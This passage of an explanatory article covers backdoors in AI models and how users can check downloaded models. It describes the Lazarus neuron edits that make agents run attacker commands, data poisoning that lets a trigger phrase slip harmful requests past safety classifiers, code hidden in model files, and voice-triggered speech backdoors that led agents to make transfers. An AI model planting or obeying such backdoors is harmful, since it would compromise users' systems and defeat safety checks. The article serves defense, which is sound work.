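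The second result holds even if the tester has the model's structure, weights and training data. It covers a narrower group of models, those that learn over random features, meaning that their first layer has random weights that never change and training adjusts only what comes after it. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method but draws the supposedly random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. For one type of random feature, detecting the pattern would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. An attacker who knows the pattern can calculate a slight change to a picture that alters the model's answer.

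This second proof does not cover ordinary deep classifiers, in which training adjusts all the layers. Researchers have since tried to extend it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the method to two modern kinds of image network. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the model classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean model. Accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, which could alert a user who knows how accurate a clean model is. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors* goes further in theory, describing backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs.

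These proofs don't show that a backdoor triggered by a sticker or a tennis ball is undetectable. In the 2022 proofs, the attacker calculates a different faint change for each picture and has to edit the image file. For the second result, the attacker must also control the random numbers used in training, as a contractor would. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. The detectors in TrojAI found many backdoors planted by poisoning, which is consistent with the proofs, but the proofs do rule out a test that could certify any model as free of backdoors.

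A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the 2022 work showed how to turn a backdoored model into one without a backdoor. One way is to average the model's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, because the noise destroys a faint signature. This works only if small changes to the picture don't change the right answer, and the noise would not remove a visible object.

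*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea for cases where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. If the rule is linear, for instance, the answer for x equals the answer for x + r minus the answer for r, for any r. The defender can choose r at random and query the model only at x + r and r, so the model never receives the input x that the attacker prepared. But whether a photo shows a wolf or a husky is far from a linear function of its pixels, so this guarantee does not apply to image classifiers.

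## What to check before using a model trained by someone else

Suppose a user downloads a husky-or-wolf classifier, tries it on 500 of their own photos, and finds that it labels 96% correctly. The classifier works on ordinary photos, but a version with the tennis-ball backdoor would get the same score. The user can make several further checks, but each covers only some of the ways an attacker could have tampered with the model. A Microsoft study from November 2026 is a good test case for these checks, although it concerns language models.

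### An agent with seven edited neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in AI agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. Their method, Lazarus, requires permission to change the model's weights but doesn't require retraining the whole model. Like the hand edits that Hong and colleagues made to image classifiers, Lazarus changes the weights of a few neurons that hardly affect the model's ordinary output. The neurons it edits are in the last layer. Each one stays almost inactive until the trigger appears in the text the agent is processing, then forces the model to write one particular token (a small piece of text), so a command of seven tokens takes about seven neurons.

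A short command is enough for an attack, because it can download and run a longer program. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent repaired a web server normally for three turns. When the server returned the error "connection refused", the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script.

Zeng and colleagues used 23 example sessions to edit seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, with a success rate of 51% using 23 examples and 84% using about 2,400. All these figures come from recorded sessions, so agents acting freely might behave somewhat differently.

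An ordinary performance test would not have exposed the edits. The altered versions of Qwen completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original. A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, and a user with only the altered version wouldn't know there was a difference.

### Opening the file

A model file can do harm before the model makes any predictions, because some formats can store program code as well as weights. In 2024 Rehberger returned to Husky AI and added a layer containing such code to its file. Embrace The Red reports that as soon as he loaded the file, the code printed a message, downloaded a picture and sent the computer's name to a remote server. An attacker could have downloaded malware in the same way.

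The newer Keras file format blocked such layers by default, but in 2024 the older formats did not. ModelScan, a free scanning tool, found the added layer and rated the problem "medium". Rehberger recommends investigating every warning, whatever its rating, and loading untrusted models only in an isolated environment.

A clean result from such a scanner means it found no suspicious code. The tennis-ball backdoor would pass because it consists only of numbers. In February 2026, Microsoft still treated malicious code in model files and backdoors in weights as separate problems that need separate tools.

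### Hashes and signatures

Changing a single weight completely changes a model file's hash, so if the hash matches the one the publisher listed, the user has the same file the publisher hashed. This helps only if an attacker can't change the listed hash too. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger stored Husky AI's hash separately from the model so that an intruder would have to tamper with both.

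A digital signature gives better protection. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. An attacker who replaces the file can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the secret key. Publishers can also sign a record of which model they started from and how they fine-tuned it. Zeng and colleagues mention two systems for this, AIBOM and C2PA.

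Checking a hash or signature will reveal whether someone edited a model with Lazarus after the publisher signed it, but it can't establish that the maker was honest. If an employee makes the same edit before the signing, the model will pass the check and the user will have an authentic copy of a backdoored model. Criminals also obtain valid signatures for ordinary software. Microsoft's security blog describes a group called Fox Tempest that offered malware signing as a service.

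Signatures are still useful because they limit whom the user has to trust. According to iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report on Lazarus, Microsoft is working on signatures for models on its Foundry platform, along with provenance checks and automatic analysis of weights.

### Honest publishers with poisoned data

An honest publisher can unknowingly release a backdoored model if someone else has poisoned the training data. Earlier experiments on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the attack's success depended more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage. In their experiments, 250 documents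 had a similar effect on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The tennis-ball model suggests why: photos without a ball don't affect the ball's weight, so adding more of them doesn't weaken the rule.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run. It adds that 100 documents were generally too few, and that the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish.

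More complicated backdoors seem to need more poisoned training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes agents that run a malicious command when a trigger appears. With 0.1% of the original training text poisoned, the backdoor remained after all later stages of training. In a model with four billion weights, it worked about 92% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary file path in the user's request, but 10% of the time when it was a rare string inserted into an unrelated task. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts.

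In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that the number of altered examples needed to plant a backdoor in a classifier, a case closer to the husky-or-wolf one, was nearly constant. As part of a fellowship at Anthropic, they studied safety classifiers, which decide whether a request to an AI system is harmful. They put a secret phrase in front of harmful requests about biology and labelled them harmless. After training on about 32 such examples, the classifier passed harmful requests containing the phrase nearly every time, whether the training set contained 8,000 or 33,000 examples. With one of Anthropic's internal data sets, 32 examples made the phrase work on 67 of 100 requests and 128 made it work on all 100, though they did only one training run for each number.

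Some of the poisoned classifiers also became more likely to misclassify inputs containing other phrases that resembled the trigger, and testers might notice this. This side effect often disappeared when the training data included correctly labelled examples of similar tricks, as a real training set probably would.

The 32 poisoned examples in the training set of 33,000 are hard to find by sampling. Someone who checks 300 examples at random has only a 25% chance of seeing one. Bowers and colleagues suggest restricting who has access to the training data, and they think an automated review of every example might catch the poison, but a user who receives only the finished classifier can't do either.

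### Comparing the weights with the original

Many downloaded models are modified versions of a published one. A user who has the original can subtract its weights from those of the downloaded model to see what changed. If an attacker has edited the tennis-ball model by hand, the only difference will be one weight that rose from 0 to 9.

Legitimate modifications also produce differences, since developers fine-tune models, merge them, or round their weights to save memory. According to Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning and rounding change the weights broadly, while a backdoor like Lazarus changes a few groups of weights by a large amount. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who co-wrote the study, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison.

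Comparing a modified model with its original shows only what changed. If the original already had a backdoor, both versions contain it, so subtracting one from the other won't reveal it. This comparison isn't possible for a model trained from scratch, because it has no original.

Fine-tuning on poisoned data is also hard to detect, because it changes the weights as broadly as fine-tuning on clean data does. The user can see that someone has trained the model further, but not whether it learned about tennis balls. In 2024, Transformer Circuits Thread, a research series from Anthropic, described a way to compare a model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. The method helped find features connected with a planted backdoor, but it required the training data for both versions, which few users have.

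### Looking for edits without the original

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find Lazarus edits without seeing the original weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with a two-hour limit and no hints about the trigger or where to look. The test included 114 edited models and 103 clean ones.

| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
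|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

The remaining audits ended without a decision. When either agent judged a model edited, it was usually right, since one agent wrongly flagged only one clean model and the other only two. But if one in 1,000 downloaded models had such a backdoor, only about 7% of GPT-6 Astra's "edited" verdicts would be correct. A "clean" verdict is less useful, because Claude Opus 5.5 gave it to 47 edited models and GPT-6 Astra never gave it.

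A purpose-built detector did better. It measures how unusual each last-layer neuron's weights are, using some features that AI agents helped identify. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. But Zeng and colleagues made all the edited models from the same three originals with the same method, and trained the detector on other models from that collection.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam rightly objects that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner works against someone who designs around it. He also complains that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, but the study reports them.

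In February 2026 Microsoft announced another scanner for language models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it relies partly on the fact that backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned training text, sometimes including the trigger. An image classifier outputs only probabilities, so a scanner can't recover its trigger this way. The methods from the TrojAI programme suit image classifiers better, but they work best for specialists who have a collection of similar models.

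### Retraining on clean data

A user with labelled data can train the model further to try to remove the backdoor. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) tested this on speech-to-text models in *You Are the Trigger*. Their trigger was one person's voice, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in use.

Researchers first trained each model to tell speakers apart, then to write a chosen phrase whenever the target spoke. For the actor Judi Dench, they used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, then wrote the phrase for 90% of her other recordings and for fewer than 2% of other people's.

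Krčo and colleagues then took models with backdoors for two other actors and retrained them on clean recordings. The table shows how often the backdoor worked:

| Model and target | Before | After training on unrelated speech | After training on similar clips without the target | After training on similar clips with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, Dev Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
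| Whisper, Naomi Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, Dev Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen, Naomi Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

Retraining almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even without the target's voice. Retraining was much less reliable for Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also accepts sound. There were only two targets, so it isn't clear why the backdoor for Naomi Watts lasted longer.

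Correctly transcribed recordings of the target removed the backdoor completely in every case. They work in the same way as correctly labelled photos of wolves with a ball. A user doesn't know the trigger but can add correctly labelled examples of likely ones to the training data. For example, a company could add recordings of its directors when training a speech model, and the owner of a face recogniser could add photos of staff in hats and sunglasses.

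Some backdoors in image classifiers survive retraining, and others become active only after the user adapts the model, so even successful retraining doesn't prove that a model is safe. It makes sense to run the remaining tests on the retrained model as well as the downloaded one.

### Testing with objects from the place of use

If the trigger is a real object, the user may be able to set off the backdoor deliberately. Someone who plans to install a face recogniser at an entrance can test it on photographs of colleagues wearing what people wear there, such as glasses, scarves, badges and helmets. Objects similar to the trigger can also set off the backdoor, as hats and headbands did with the bandana backdoor in experiments by Wenger and colleagues.

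Suppose a certain kind of sunglasses makes the recogniser name the target person 70% of the time. If five colleagues wear them in photos, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.3^5, or 99.8%. One error could be an ordinary mistake, but if the model gives several people the same wrong name and identifies them correctly without the sunglasses, a backdoor is a likely explanation.

Testing 40 objects in this way takes 200 photos. If none of the objects causes a misclassification, the user has good evidence that none is a reliable trigger in similar light and at a similar distance. The attacker may still have chosen an object that wasn't tested, or a pattern that nobody would wear by chance.

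In a July 2026 LessWrong forum post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. Ordinary language models are full of rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the instruction "Respond Spanish:". A search for hidden rules would turn up countless such harmless ones.

Hughes and colleagues found it hard to recover the trigger even when they knew the attacker's aim. They had trained language models to comply with harmful requests when a certain word or topic appeared. Trying thousands of words and word fragments one by one revealed most of the single-word triggers, but many other words had the same effect. Two searches that used gradients found only such substitutes. A third, which also measured how the gradients change, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

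An image classifier has a fixed set of labels, so its user can consider which wrong labels would benefit someone. If the classifier identifies people at an entrance, those labels are the names of people who are allowed in, and testing can concentrate on errors that produce those names.

### Asking a second model

The user can also run two classifiers from different makers and look for disagreements. Suppose each labels 95% of ordinary photos correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If there are only two possible labels, they disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of ordinary photos. If one has the tennis-ball backdoor, it labels a wolf with a ball "husky", while the other labels it correctly 95% of the time. Comparing their labels would therefore expose about 95% of attacks, even if nobody knows the trigger. But a person would have to check almost one ordinary photo in ten.

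However, two classifiers with different names may not be independent. If both makers started from the same pre-trained network or used the same public pictures, both models could have the same backdoor. The second model can also have its own backdoor, and the study of safety classifiers shows that this applies even to models used to guard another model.

If the downloaded model is a modified version of a published one, the original can serve as the second model. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* recommends this comparison for speech models. The choice of test matters, because the share of words the backdoored Whisper got wrong rose from 6.7% to 13.2% on one standard set of recordings but only from 3.5% to 4.2% on another. A higher error rate shows that the modification did some damage, but careless fine-tuning can do that too.

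### Limiting what an answer can set off

A backdoor may escape all these checks, so the user should also limit the harm a wrong answer can do. With Lazarus, the damage depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on how many neurons were edited. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping passwords, sensitive files and important systems out of the agent's reach unless it needs them, recording what it does, and having a person approve commands before they run. Microsoft's guidance, as reported by Help Net Security, adds running the agent's code in isolation and restricting its internet access.

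The speech study shows that a backdoor in one model can cause errors in other systems that use its output. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper to add a request for a $5,000 transfer whenever Judi Dench spoke, and it did so for 93% of her recordings. They passed some of these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. Depending on the agent, 48% to 82% of the transcripts with the added request led to a transfer. The agents had no backdoor, but they followed what looked like an instruction from their user. Confirming each payment through a separate channel, as Help Net Security suggests, would prevent the transfer even if every check on the speech model had failed.

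Limiting what a model can decide alone also works for image classifiers. If an entrance requires a badge as well as a face match, someone wearing sunglasses that trigger a backdoor still can't get in without a badge. It helps to save the pictures behind important decisions too, because an investigator who has a picture with the trigger can use explanation tools to look for it. The husky-or-wolf classifier needs few limits on its decisions if it only sorts photos for a biologist who looks at them anyway.

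### How likely an attack is

Researchers disagree about how realistic these attacks are. Hughes and colleagues consider current poisoning experiments unrealistic because they rely on cheap fine-tuning that damages the model. Their own backdoored models became easier to manipulate with ordinary tricks, and accuracy on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points, depending on the version. Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy such models. Kirkwood thinks Microsoft's description of Lazarus as a "sleeper agent" attack "gets ahead of the evidence". The Decoder points out that an attacker must first get access to the training data to poison it, and that the backdoor must then survive the defences applied after training.

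Attackers who want control of a computer, for example to steal passwords, also have little reason to put a backdoor in a classifier. It is easier to hide code in the model file that runs as soon as someone loads the file and needs no trigger. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to make a camera misidentify one person without leaving malware behind.

The counterargument is that backdoors now take little data and computation to create, and one altered model can reach many users. Lazarus needed 23 examples and a few hundred gradient steps for one model. Edited versions of another performed almost normally, which weakens the objection that backdoors ruin models. Attackers may not need much expertise either, since Claude Code, a programming agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea by itself in February 2026. Zeng and colleagues add that people often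 run agents on modified copies of models from public collections, not on the original release.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that a tampered copy of a model can get into circulation. As a demonstration, it edited a language model to state a particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard tests. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a trigger backdoor in a widely used model outside research, and Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus when it published the study. The lack of known cases suggests that attackers mostly prefer other methods, but this evidence is weaker than it would be for ordinary malware, because victims are less likely to notice a backdoor.

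Scanning the file, verifying its signature and comparing it with a published original take little time and are the most worthwhile checks for most users. The first two also protect against more common attacks. Photographing 40 objects or running a second classifier is worth the extra effort when a wrong answer could open a door or steer a car.
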